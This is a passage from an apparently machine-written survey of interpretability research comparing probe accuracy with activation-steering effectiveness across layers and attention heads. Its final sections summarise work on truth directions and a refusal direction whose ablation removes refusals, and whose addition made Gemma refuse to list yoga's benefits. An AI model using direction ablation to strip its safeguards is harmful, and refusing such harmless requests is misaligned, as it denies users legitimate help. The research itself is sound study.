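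It is doubtful that steering works at all in MiniCPM. Wang and colleagues steered it towards joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27, which span the band, and the probability of joy rose by 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. The same test on Phi-4 gave a rise of 0.415. The MiniCPM result is as small as the one at layer 27 of Qwen, which they treat as no effect. The steer-best layer for MiniCPM is the highest point of a curve that may be mostly noise, yet it counts as a third confirmation of the band. Wang and colleagues call MiniCPM a boundary case. Their formula for predicting the steering peak from probe accuracy and the number of remaining layers is also off by nine layers for this model.

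Results from text models fit the 0.5 to 0.75 band poorly. The three truthfulness peaks in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep lie at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.44, all below the band. The band is a sensible place to start a layer search for emotion, but the evidence doesn't justify skipping the search.

### Speaker traits in speech recognisers

Bourrel and colleagues trained probes to detect a speaker's sex, age group and accent from activations in three speech recognisers: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. Each model's encoder, the part that turns sound into activations, has 24 layers, and the researchers recorded activations before the first layer and after each one. The clips came from Mozilla Common Voice, which is crowd-sourced, and the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same English passage.

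On Common Voice, the speaker's sex was easy to read, with a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.94 (which combines precision and recall and weights each class equally). Accent was harder to read, and age was hardest, with a best score of 0.40 against 0.20 for guessing. The layer where probes scored highest depended on both the trait and the model. In Whisper it was layer 9 for sex, 13 for age and 17 for accent, and in HuBERT it was layer 12 for sex, 8 for age and 13 for accent.

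To steer, they took the mean difference between a group with more transcription errors and a group with fewer, and added it at every time step of one layer for clips from the group with more errors. They then ranked the layers by probe accuracy and by the largest drop in word error rate at any strength they had tried. The two rankings were unrelated for sex in Whisper, where steering peaked at a much later layer than probing. They agreed fairly well for age in HuBERT, where the peaks were one layer apart. When they steered with the probe's weights instead of the mean difference, the rank correlation was −0.29 in Whisper, which was not statistically significant, and 0.51 for age in HuBERT on the Speech Accent Archive.

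The result for Whisper is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. Whisper's word error rate on Common Voice differs by only 0.76 percentage points between the sexes, so steering has little room to help. The settings that reliably reduced errors did so by 0.22 to 0.24 points. If the steering curve across layers is mostly noise at that scale, the correlation would be near zero whether or not the best layers truly differ. Choosing the best of several strengths at each layer adds to the noise. HuBERT has a larger gap, 9.9 points between teenagers and people in their forties, and steering reduced errors for the teenagers by 0.44 points. This clearer benefit may be why its two curves agree.

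The agreement in HuBERT also depends on the choice of probe. The probe that peaks at layer 13 separates the two age groups used for steering. On the same corpus, a probe trained to tell five age groups apart peaks at layer 8, four layers before the steering peak. A gap can therefore appear because the probe detects a broader concept than the one being steered. This can't explain the Whisper case, where the probe and the steering vector both contrasted men with women.

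The late steering peak in Whisper also needs careful interpretation. It falls at index 23, near the end of the encoder, but a separate decoder then writes the transcript from the encoder's output. The whole decoder therefore still processes the result of the edit, whereas few layers remain after an edit near the end of a language model. HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 have no such decoder, so an edit at the same index is not equivalent in those models.

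Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings that had looked promising or informative in earlier sweeps. In nine of them, the 95% interval for the change in errors lay entirely below zero, but no reduction reached 0.7 points. Larger shifts in later probes did not reliably come with larger reductions in errors. In one Whisper setting, steering raised the share of clips that the next layer's probe assigned to the target sex from 5.5% to 99.9%. The share was still 96.5% at the end of the encoder, but errors fell by only 0.24 points. In HuBERT, steering Spanish speakers towards English speakers raised the equivalent share from 2.8% to only 47.2%, yet gave the largest reduction in errors, 0.68 points, on a sample of 36 clips.

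### Text-diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens and refines every position in parallel over dozens or hundreds of steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared layers in four such models to decide where to steer in their main experiments. Two of them, MDLM and SEDD, each have 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They share an architecture and training data, but MDLM learned to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD learned to estimate probability ratios using an objective called score entropy. The other two, Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion), also learned by filling in masks.

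They probed sentiment on 2,000 film reviews with half the tokens masked. For steering they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They found the directions whose strength differs most between positive and negative reviews, then shifted the activations along 50 of them per layer, in three neighbouring layers at once. The swing is how much the share of positive texts differs between the two extreme steering strengths.

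| MDLM layers | Probe accuracy in those layers | Steering swing (percentage points) | Perplexity across strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 | 40–43 |

Probing peaks at layer 8, but steering works best at layers 5 to 7, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a stark mismatch. The practical loss is small, since steering at layers 7 to 9, centred on the probing peak, produces a swing only 5% smaller than the best. However, layers 5 to 7 were the earliest they tried, so the true steering peak may lie earlier and the loss may be larger. But steering at layers 5 to 7 also moved the perplexity of the generated text over a wider range, so their advantage might shrink if side effects were equal.

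Over the layers tested, steering gets stronger with depth in SEDD, whereas it gets weaker in MDLM. The swing in SEDD is 38.8 points at layers 5 to 7 and 90.8 at layers 8 to 10. Probe accuracy also rises towards the end, to 83.2% at layer 11, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that SEDD has no mismatch. But in both models, the best steering window they report ends one layer before the probing peak, so the models differ in how steering changes with depth rather than in the distance between the peaks.

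Dream has no measurable gap. Probing peaks at layer 17 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic, and the same layers gave the strongest results in direct steering comparisons. Its sentiment probe is nearly flat, staying between 97.6% and 98.2% from layer 13 onwards. Zhou and colleagues describe a mild mismatch in LLaDA, similar to MDLM's, but they use a different comparison for LLaDA, between layer 14, which has the single most discriminating direction, and layer 26, which steers best. LLaDA's sentiment probe peaks at 98.1% at layer 23 and is still at 98.0% at layer 26, so reading and steering nearly coincide, with steering peaking slightly later.

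Zhou and colleagues infer from these results that the training objective, not the architecture, determines whether the best layers for reading and changing a concept differ. MDLM and SEDD are a good pair for testing this because they differ in little else. But the comparison has only one trained network for each objective, so a difference between them could also come from randomness in training. The steering tool may also contribute, because SEDD spreads its sentiment signal at layer 7 over 2.6 times as many directions as MDLM, and shifting a fixed number of directions may capture less of it.

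Steering strength matters too. The layer comparison in MDLM used strengths up to 3. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues steered SEDD at layers 5 to 7 with a strength of 11. This raised a sentiment classifier's average confidence that the text was positive from 23% to 97%, with perplexity under their limit of 100. The layers that look poor for SEDD in the layer comparison can therefore steer sentiment almost completely at a higher strength.

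The larger models give the idea little support, because Dream and LLaDA share MDLM's masking objective but lack its early steering peak. Dream could be an exception, since its developers started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-word model, and its layers may have kept their earlier roles. But LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. The text models in the previous section also weaken the idea. Each was trained to predict the next word, yet steering worked best before the probing peak for truthfulness and after it for sentiment. The objective may well influence where steering works, but testing this would require several networks trained with each objective and the same steering vector method in all of them.

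### Matches and mismatches

The gap in the table below is the steer-best layer minus the probe-best layer, divided by the number of layers, so a negative value means that steering works best at an earlier layer than probing. For experiments that steered three layers at once, the gap uses the middle layer. Some gaps are positive and others are negative, and the largest comes from one of the weakest steering effects.

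| Model | Concept | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer | Gap | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Emotion | 27 | 20 | −0.25 | Mismatch, well supported only for joy |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Emotion | 25 | 15 | −0.31 | Mismatch |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Emotion | 10 | 19 | +0.25 | Unclear, since four-layer steering towards joy had no measurable effect |
| Whisper-medium | Speaker sex | 9 | 23 | +0.58 | Mismatch, but with steering effects of about 0.2 points |
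| HuBERT-large | Speaker age | 13 | 12 | −0.04 | Match |
| MDLM | Sentiment | 8 | 5–7 | −0.17 | Small mismatch, with a loss of about 5% |
| SEDD | Sentiment | 11 | 8–10 | −0.17 | Near match, from two steering windows |
| Dream | Sentiment | 17 | 17 | 0 | Match |
| Dream | Topic | 23 | 23 | 0 | Match |
| LLaDA | Sentiment | 23 | 26 | +0.09 | Near match |

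## Attention heads chosen by probe accuracy

The sweeps in the previous two sections tested whole layers. Attention heads are much smaller, and LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 1,024 of them (32 in each of 32 layers). Steering each head requires generating and grading a new set of answers, whereas one pass over the data provides the activations needed to train probes on all of them. Researchers have therefore often used probe accuracy to choose which heads to steer. The best-known method that does this is inference-time intervention (Li et al., 2023).

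### Inference-time intervention

Probes on LLaMA-7B's activations classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model itself gave true answers. Li and colleagues tried to close this gap in four steps.

1. They paired each question with each of its reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the output of every head at the last token of each pair.
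2. For every head they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads scored no better than chance. The best, head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3%.
3. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top K.
4. While the model wrote its answer, they added a fixed vector to the output of each of those K heads at every new token.

The last step changes the attention formula from the first section to

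x(l+1) = x(l) + Σₕ Qₕ · ( Attₕ(Pₕ · x(l)) + α σₕ θₕ )

where θₕ is a unit vector for head h (zero for heads outside the top K), σₕ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θₕ, and α is the strength.

A search on a tenth of the questions led to the choice of K = 48 heads and a shift of α = 15 standard deviations. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a head with 83% accuracy has class averages about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so the shift is roughly ten times the distance from a typical false answer to a typical true one.

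Their main score multiplies the share of answers a judge model rates true by the share it rates informative, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. They tuned α separately for each variant below. KL measures the side effect on ordinary web text.

| Variant | Best α | True × informative | True | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
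| Top heads, random direction | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Top heads, probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Top heads, mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |
| All heads, mean difference | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 0.08 |
| Point-wise selection | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 1.95 |

Steering with the mean difference beat steering with the probe's weights by 7.5 points at the same heads, so the best vectors for reading and steering differ even within single heads. The mean difference also changed the model's behavior on unrelated text more than four times as much.

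Point-wise selection ignores the boundaries between heads. Li and colleagues joined the outputs of all heads into one long vector and trained a single probe on it, which reached 84.4% accuracy. They then steered the entries with the largest probe weights, choosing as many entries as the top K heads contain. This produced more true answers than the other selection methods, but only about 71% of the answers were informative, compared with 94% when they steered whole heads.

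Inference-Time Intervention concludes that picking whole heads is a good way to keep the intervention sparse. The comparison with steering all heads supports that, but it doesn't show which heads to pick. The random-direction control changed the vector and kept the same heads. The paper did not test random heads or heads with low probe accuracy, so we can't tell from these results whether any other 48 heads would have worked as well.

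### Non-linear probes

The first improvements to inference-time intervention still chose heads by probe accuracy but used a better probe. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer. It also averaged activations over several final tokens, four for the probe and six for the steering vector. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the true answer first was 33.5% without steering, 36.4% with the original method and 50.2% with the new one. Going back to the linear probe lowered this share by about 7 points, and going back to a single token lowered it by about 9.

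The new probes were more accurate than linear ones mainly in the first six layers. Hoscilowicz and colleagues inferred that knowledge of truth is spread over many more heads than linear probes suggest. If they are right, a ranking of heads by probe accuracy depends heavily on the type of probe. They did not test random heads either.

### Random heads in Alpaca-7B

Wang and Veitch (2025) ran that test in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and kept the TruthfulQA task, the per-head probes and the mean-difference shift. They steered the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy out of 1,024, then did the same with 16 heads drawn at random, repeating the random draw 16 times with a range of strengths. The heads chosen by probe accuracy scored clearly higher on the truthful-and-informative measure, with a p-value of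 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

If the experiment had stopped there, it would have been strong support for choosing heads by probe. But Wang and Veitch suspected that the shift itself was too weak to be a fair test of a head, so they looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They turned TruthfulQA into 6,560 training pairs of a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question x, and trained the edit to minimise

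Σ [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

where π₀ is the original model's probability and π the edited model's. This objective, called IPO, comes from work on training models from human preferences. It raises the odds of the true answer over the false one by a set amount, 1/(2τ), and penalises going further. At the values of τ they tried, 0.1 to 0.5, the target lies between 5 nats and 1 nat.

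The edit itself changes the output of a layer to

x(l+1) + (a·o) Σₕ Qₕ bₕ

where o is the joined output of all 32 heads in the layer, and training sets both a and b. The vector bₕ plays the part of the fixed shift θₕ, and a·o makes its strength depend on the input. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set bₕ to zero for all the others.

When b was trained in every head, the edit gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers, far better than the original shift. Wang and Veitch treat this as the best that fine-tuning can do, although the edit changes only the matrices Qₕ, by a small amount. Training b in just the 16 probe-selected heads worked about as well. Training it in 16 random heads also worked about as well in many of the draws, even though the same random sets had looked useless under the mean-difference shift.

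Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so a further experiment repeated the training on one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the full sixteen-head edit, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

Of the 24 randomly drawn heads, 5 were each sufficient alone. If that share held for the whole model, between 100 and 400 heads would be. Location still matters, since the other 19 fell short. The sample provides little evidence about how the heads the probe ranked highest would compare, because a random draw of 24 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the top 16. The result also covers only one model and one concept.

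The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. The probes were trained on the same kind of fixed answers, so the heads where they are most accurate plausibly also have more effect on those probabilities. But a model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else, because both may be unlikely. The answer margin in the truthfulness sweeps is also a score of this kind, so the sweeps may overstate how well reading and steering agree for text the model writes itself.

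### A weak edit favours the probe's choice

Probe accuracy and the mean difference are computed from the same activations. In a head where the probe does badly, the average activations for true and false statements are close together, so the estimated difference between them is mostly sampling noise.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a head's output consists of 128 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. About 60% of TruthfulQA, the share Wang and Veitch trained on, contains some 1,570 true and 2,010 false answers. The sampling error in the mean difference then has an expected squared length of

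128 · (1/1570 + 1/2010) ≈ 0.145

which is a length of about 0.38. In a head with 83% probe accuracy, the real difference is about 1.93 long, so the estimate points almost exactly the right way (a cosine of 0.98, where 1 is perfect alignment). In a head with 55% accuracy the real difference is only 0.25 long, shorter than the error, and the cosine drops to about 0.55. The σₕ in the formula gives both heads a push of α standard deviations, so the second head gets the same large push in a direction that is mostly noise.

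Random heads may therefore fail because their steering vectors are bad, even if the heads would be good places to steer, a possibility Wang and Veitch raise. This also explains why it still makes sense to choose heads by probe accuracy when steering with the mean difference, since the probe then checks the quality of the vector. *IDEEA* (2026), a method that adapts the steering vector to each input, still steers only the top K heads by probe accuracy, on the grounds that heads with chance-level probe accuracy add a noisy direction and damage the model.

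### An optimised edit can create the behaviour

Training the edit on the model's outputs removes the noise problem but makes success harder to interpret. The training looks for any vector the head can write into the residual stream that later layers turn into truthful answers, even if the head has never written anything like it before.

The single-head edits also depend on other heads. Wang and Veitch restrict b to the chosen head, but the strength a·o depends on the output of every head in that layer, so the edit can use information about the question from 32 heads while writing through one. A successful edit thus shows that later layers respond to what arrives through this head, but not that the unedited model uses the head to decide whether to tell the truth.

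Someone who only wants more truthful answers can use any of the five heads. But someone who wants to monitor honesty by watching a few heads needs those heads to be necessary for the behaviour, or at least special in some way. If editing other heads works equally well, a successful edit is no evidence that they are. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits give little or no evidence about where a behaviour is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had found much the same for facts stored in a model's weights.

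One objection to this conclusion is that the optimised edit may be strong enough to push every site to the ceiling, which would hide real differences between heads, just as the weak shift exaggerates them. The single-head test partly answers this, since most heads did not reach the ceiling. A stricter test would remove a head's normal output, which neither edit does, and check whether truthfulness falls.

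### Heads ranked by their effect on the next token

One can instead keep the simple mean-difference vector and choose heads by that vector's effect on the output. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) did this for mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B.

They gave each model a terse prompt that asked for the answer directly, graded the answers, and recorded each head's activation at the last token of the prompt. For every head, θₕ is the average activation before correct answers minus the average before incorrect ones, scaled to unit length. The steering formula is the one Li and colleagues used, but the ranking is new. Let p₊ be the distribution of the first word or symbol the model writes when its answer turns out correct, and p₋ the same for incorrect answers. The score of a head is

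sₕ = ( Uᵀ (p₊ − p₋) ) · ( Qₕ σₕ θₕ )

where U is the model's final output matrix. The second bracket is what steering the head adds to the residual stream, and the first is the direction in the stream that favours openings typical of correct answers. A head scores high if steering it makes such an opening more likely.

The score does not account for the layers between the head and the output, so it is unreliable for comparing heads at different depths. Dutta and colleagues therefore considered only a band of late layers where the scores are large, and steered the eight highest-scoring heads there. In a search on held-out problems, the best band was the last layer for Llama and the last two layers for Qwen. As a baseline, they steered the eight heads with the highest probe accuracy in the whole model, using the same mean-difference vectors. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

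| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | Probe-selected heads | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
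| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

GSM8K and SVAMP contain school-level word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition-style ones. COMPASS raised accuracy in all nine cases, and steering the probe-selected heads lowered it in eight.

The drop is weaker evidence against probes than it looks. Dutta and colleagues tried strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations for the baseline and kept the best. If they had included very small strengths, the baseline could hardly have fallen below the unsteered model. The result shows that strong steering at the probe's heads is harmful, but not whether weaker steering would help. The two sets of heads also sit at different depths, because the baseline draws on the whole network, and there is no run with the most accurate heads from the late band.

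A control within the band is better evidence that the choice of head matters. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% when the selected heads were steered, 41.1% with eight random heads from the same band, and 39.7% with the selected heads and a random direction. Without steering, it scored 40.8% in this experiment and 42.4% in the table above, so steering gained 4.2 or 2.8 points. The effect was larger on GSM8K, where steering only the top-ranked head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half of the gain from eight heads.

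The selected heads seem to change how the answer begins. Correct answers often opened with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. The steered models wrote out a short derivation where the prompt had asked for none, and Qwen's average GSM8K answer grew from 68 to 138 tokens. Late layers are a natural place to change an opening word, and they also did well in the sweeps that measured sentiment on a single next word. The probes may detect something else, such as how hard the problem is, which steering can't change.

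Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found no such gain with a model that already writes out its reasoning. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle that involves searching and backtracking. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the text. Yet steering the heads where activations for right and wrong answers were furthest apart was no more reliable than steering random heads, and neither gave a consistent improvement. On 256 test problems, steering with the mean difference fixed five answers and spoiled four, while a vector trained directly to make correct answers more likely fixed five and spoiled three. Adding a fixed vector can prompt a model to start calculating, but it probably can't do the calculation, which would explain why no choice of head helped.

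### Other tests of the probe ranking

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) argue in *LocUS* that probe accuracy is a weak way to select heads because heads that detect a property don't necessarily write it to the output. In their models, probes could read a property from many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly in the directions of related words. They rank heads by how much of each head's output they can rebuild from the output-matrix vectors of those words, such as "stupid" and "hate" for toxicity.

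The LocUS paper compared this ranking with the probe ranking, using equal numbers of heads, on toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even without LocUS's further step of restricting the steering vector, steering its heads reduced the unwanted behaviour more in seven of the nine cases. In DeepSeek's 7B model, steering the probe-selected heads raised the rate of toxic answers from 24% to 33%. But the LocUS method also disturbed the model more, with higher perplexity on Wikipedia text in all nine cases. Some of its advantage may come from stronger steering, because the paper tried only the published strengths for the probe-based method. For its own method, it kept the strength that worked best among those that at most doubled perplexity and barely lowered scores on a general-knowledge test.

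Probe selection does better in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with ranking heads by how much patching in their activations from a contrasting prompt raises the likelihood of the contrasting response. In Qwen-14B, across nine combinations of task and steering method, the patching ranking had a higher average success rate than the probe ranking in six and tied in one. But when the model was steered towards answering in verse by overwriting each head's output with a scaled average, the probe's heads succeeded 45% of the time and the patching heads 20%. The probe's heads also beat random heads in six of the nine combinations, a reasonable record for a method that doesn't use the model's output.

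High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee any steering effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) replicated the head-selection procedure on several models. In Llama, the best head reached a validation accuracy of 0.785, but steering the selected heads gave no positive gain. The paper's main average excludes Llama for that reason, so it covers only models in which the procedure worked.

The choice of heads can matter far more than it did in Wang and Veitch's experiment. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which deals with conflicts between instructions of different priority, chose heads by ranking their direct contribution to the output scores. Steering a random half of all heads instead worked much worse and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads rejected by the ranking was worse still, and in some settings worse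 than not steering at all.

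## Sites used in studies of truth and refusal

Li and colleagues used probe accuracy to choose which attention heads to edit for truthfulness. Two other early studies, one of truth and one of refusal, chose their sites by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. This method selects sites that affect the model's answer, while a probe can also select sites that contain the relevant information but don't affect the answer.

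### Truth located by patching

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Before training any probe, they used activation patching to find which activations affect the model's answer. The prompt showed two statements with the labels TRUE and FALSE, then the Chicago statement, then "This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and swapped activations from that run into the original one token and layer at a time. After each swap, they compared the log-probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word.

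In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of sites had a clear effect:

- Group (a) lies on the city's name and probably encodes which city it is.
- Group (b) lies on the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.
- Group (c) lies at the end of the prompt. The final output matrix turns these activations into words like "true" and "TRUE", so they already hold the answer.

Marks and Tegmark inferred that group (b) stores whether the statement is true, because it comes after the whole statement and affects the verdict. They used the latest layer of this group for their plots and probes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this is layer 15 of 40, at the full stop. Its relative depth of 0.38 is within the 0.31 to 0.44 range where steering for truthfulness worked best in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep.

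Plots of the activations separated true from false statements, and they looked similar at every layer from the early-middle to the late-middle part of the network, so reading alone would not have singled out layer 15. True and false statements can therefore still be told apart at the full stop in layers where swapping the activation there no longer has much effect on the verdict, probably because later tokens have already collected the information.

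What a probe picks up can also change with depth. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate along the same axis as their negations, but in the opposite direction. The axes are roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and line up only later. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers encode something like the association between a city and a country, which is as strong in the false "Paris is not in France" as in the true "Paris is in France". A probe trained at an early layer only on affirmative statements could therefore be very accurate without detecting truth.

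The site that patching identifies also depends on the input. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop held information about the whole statement when the statement was about cities, but not when it was about the meaning of Spanish words. The experiments also prompted the model for an explicit verdict, and it might rely on other sites when it writes its own text.

### Probes with similar accuracy and different effects

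Marks and Tegmark next kept the site fixed and varied the direction. They trained probes on several sets of statements, then added each probe's direction to the activations in group (b) while the model judged statements about Spanish words, which were absent from all the training sets. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect,

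NIE = (PD\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

where PD is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), PD⁻ is its average over false statements, PD⁺ is its average over true statements, and PD\* is its average over false statements after the edit. An NIE of 0 means that the edit did nothing. An NIE of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real true ones. If PD were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an edit that raised the first figure to 0.4 would have an NIE of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. For edits that make true statements look false, the formula swaps the two classes.

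| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
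| "x is larger than y" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "x is larger than y" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

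The probing methods classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, but their directions had very different effects. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction from the city statements moved false statements 77% of the way to true, while the logistic-regression direction moved them 13%. Across the four truth datasets, the mean-difference direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, some of which included a third, unsupervised method. The gap between methods was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

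Higher probe accuracy did not bring a larger effect either. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish statements more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" statements alone. But in the smaller model, the mean-difference direction from both sets had a normalized indirect effect of 0.26 for making the model treat false statements as true, compared with 0.71 for the direction from "larger than" statements alone.

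Some of the advantage of the mean difference comes from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. Adding the mean difference Δμ shifts the activation by the full distance between the two class averages. For a unit-length logistic-regression direction w, their rule adds a vector of length w·Δμ, which is that distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and Δμ. The logistic-regression edit is therefore shorter whenever the two directions differ. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing the methods at equal side effect, and the mean difference still did better for truthfulness.

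A large effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. The last two rows of the table use directions trained on ordinary text that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word, with no true or false statements in it. The mean-difference direction from this text had an NIE of 0.70 in the smaller model. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so the edit may have changed how plausible a statement seemed.

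All these directions acted at the same sites, so a weak direction can make group (b) look unimportant. For example, the logistic-regression direction from the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had an NIE of only 0.07 there in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### A refusal vector chosen by its effect

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the activations that control refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations on these tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then computed the difference between the two groups' means at every layer and template token. For a model with 32 layers and five template tokens, this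 gives 160 candidate vectors.

They chose one candidate per model by testing interventions on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests, without using probe accuracy. The vector had to meet three conditions:

1. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.
2. Ablating its direction changes the model's predictions on harmless requests very little.
3. It comes from the first 80% of the layers.

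Among the vectors that passed, they kept the one whose direction mattered most for refusing harmful requests.

The third condition excludes the last layers because they are close to the output matrix. A direction there may stand for particular words that open a refusal, such as "I", so editing it would change the choice of those words but not the higher-level concept. This rule is sensible for finding a concept, but the search could not have found a late site even if one had worked best. Sadeghi and Becker's best layer for steering sentiment in LLaMA, at a relative depth of 0.875, would have failed this condition. The absence of late layers among the refusal sites is therefore not evidence about where refusal can be steered.

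Adding the vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from, made the models refuse harmless requests, which shows that changing this layer can induce refusal. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The ablation test removes the direction from all layers at once, so it shows that the direction matters but not at which layers.

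Arditi and colleagues didn't measure a probe curve, so their results don't show how far the chosen layer is from the one where a probe does best. They did show that searching over both layers and tokens is practical with a few dozen validation prompts. They also warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this ambiguity in the chat models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last template token before the reply. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request, but the template tokens seem to have a special role in refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out of the prompt, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from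 96% to 58.9%. The rates for the other two models fell from 100% to 85.3% and from 98% to 81.3%.

Most harmful requests lead to refusal and most harmless ones don't, so ordinary examples can't show which of the two a position encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each layer they took the average activation of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless requests, and scored each exception by

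s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

where h is the exception's activation. A positive s means that the exception lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless requests mostly had negative scores at nearly every layer of all three models, so activations there group by harmfulness. At the last template token the pattern was reversed, so activations there group by whether the model refuses. The reversal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

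The two positions also gave different steering vectors. In Llama 3, adding the mean difference from the request's last token (the harmfulness vector) made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, with the best result at layer 9. The vector from the last template token reached 100%, at layer 11. Because these layers are close together, the vectors differ mainly in the token they come from. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the vectors from the two positions was only about 0.1. The harmfulness vector was much less effective at causing refusal in Qwen2 and Llama 2.

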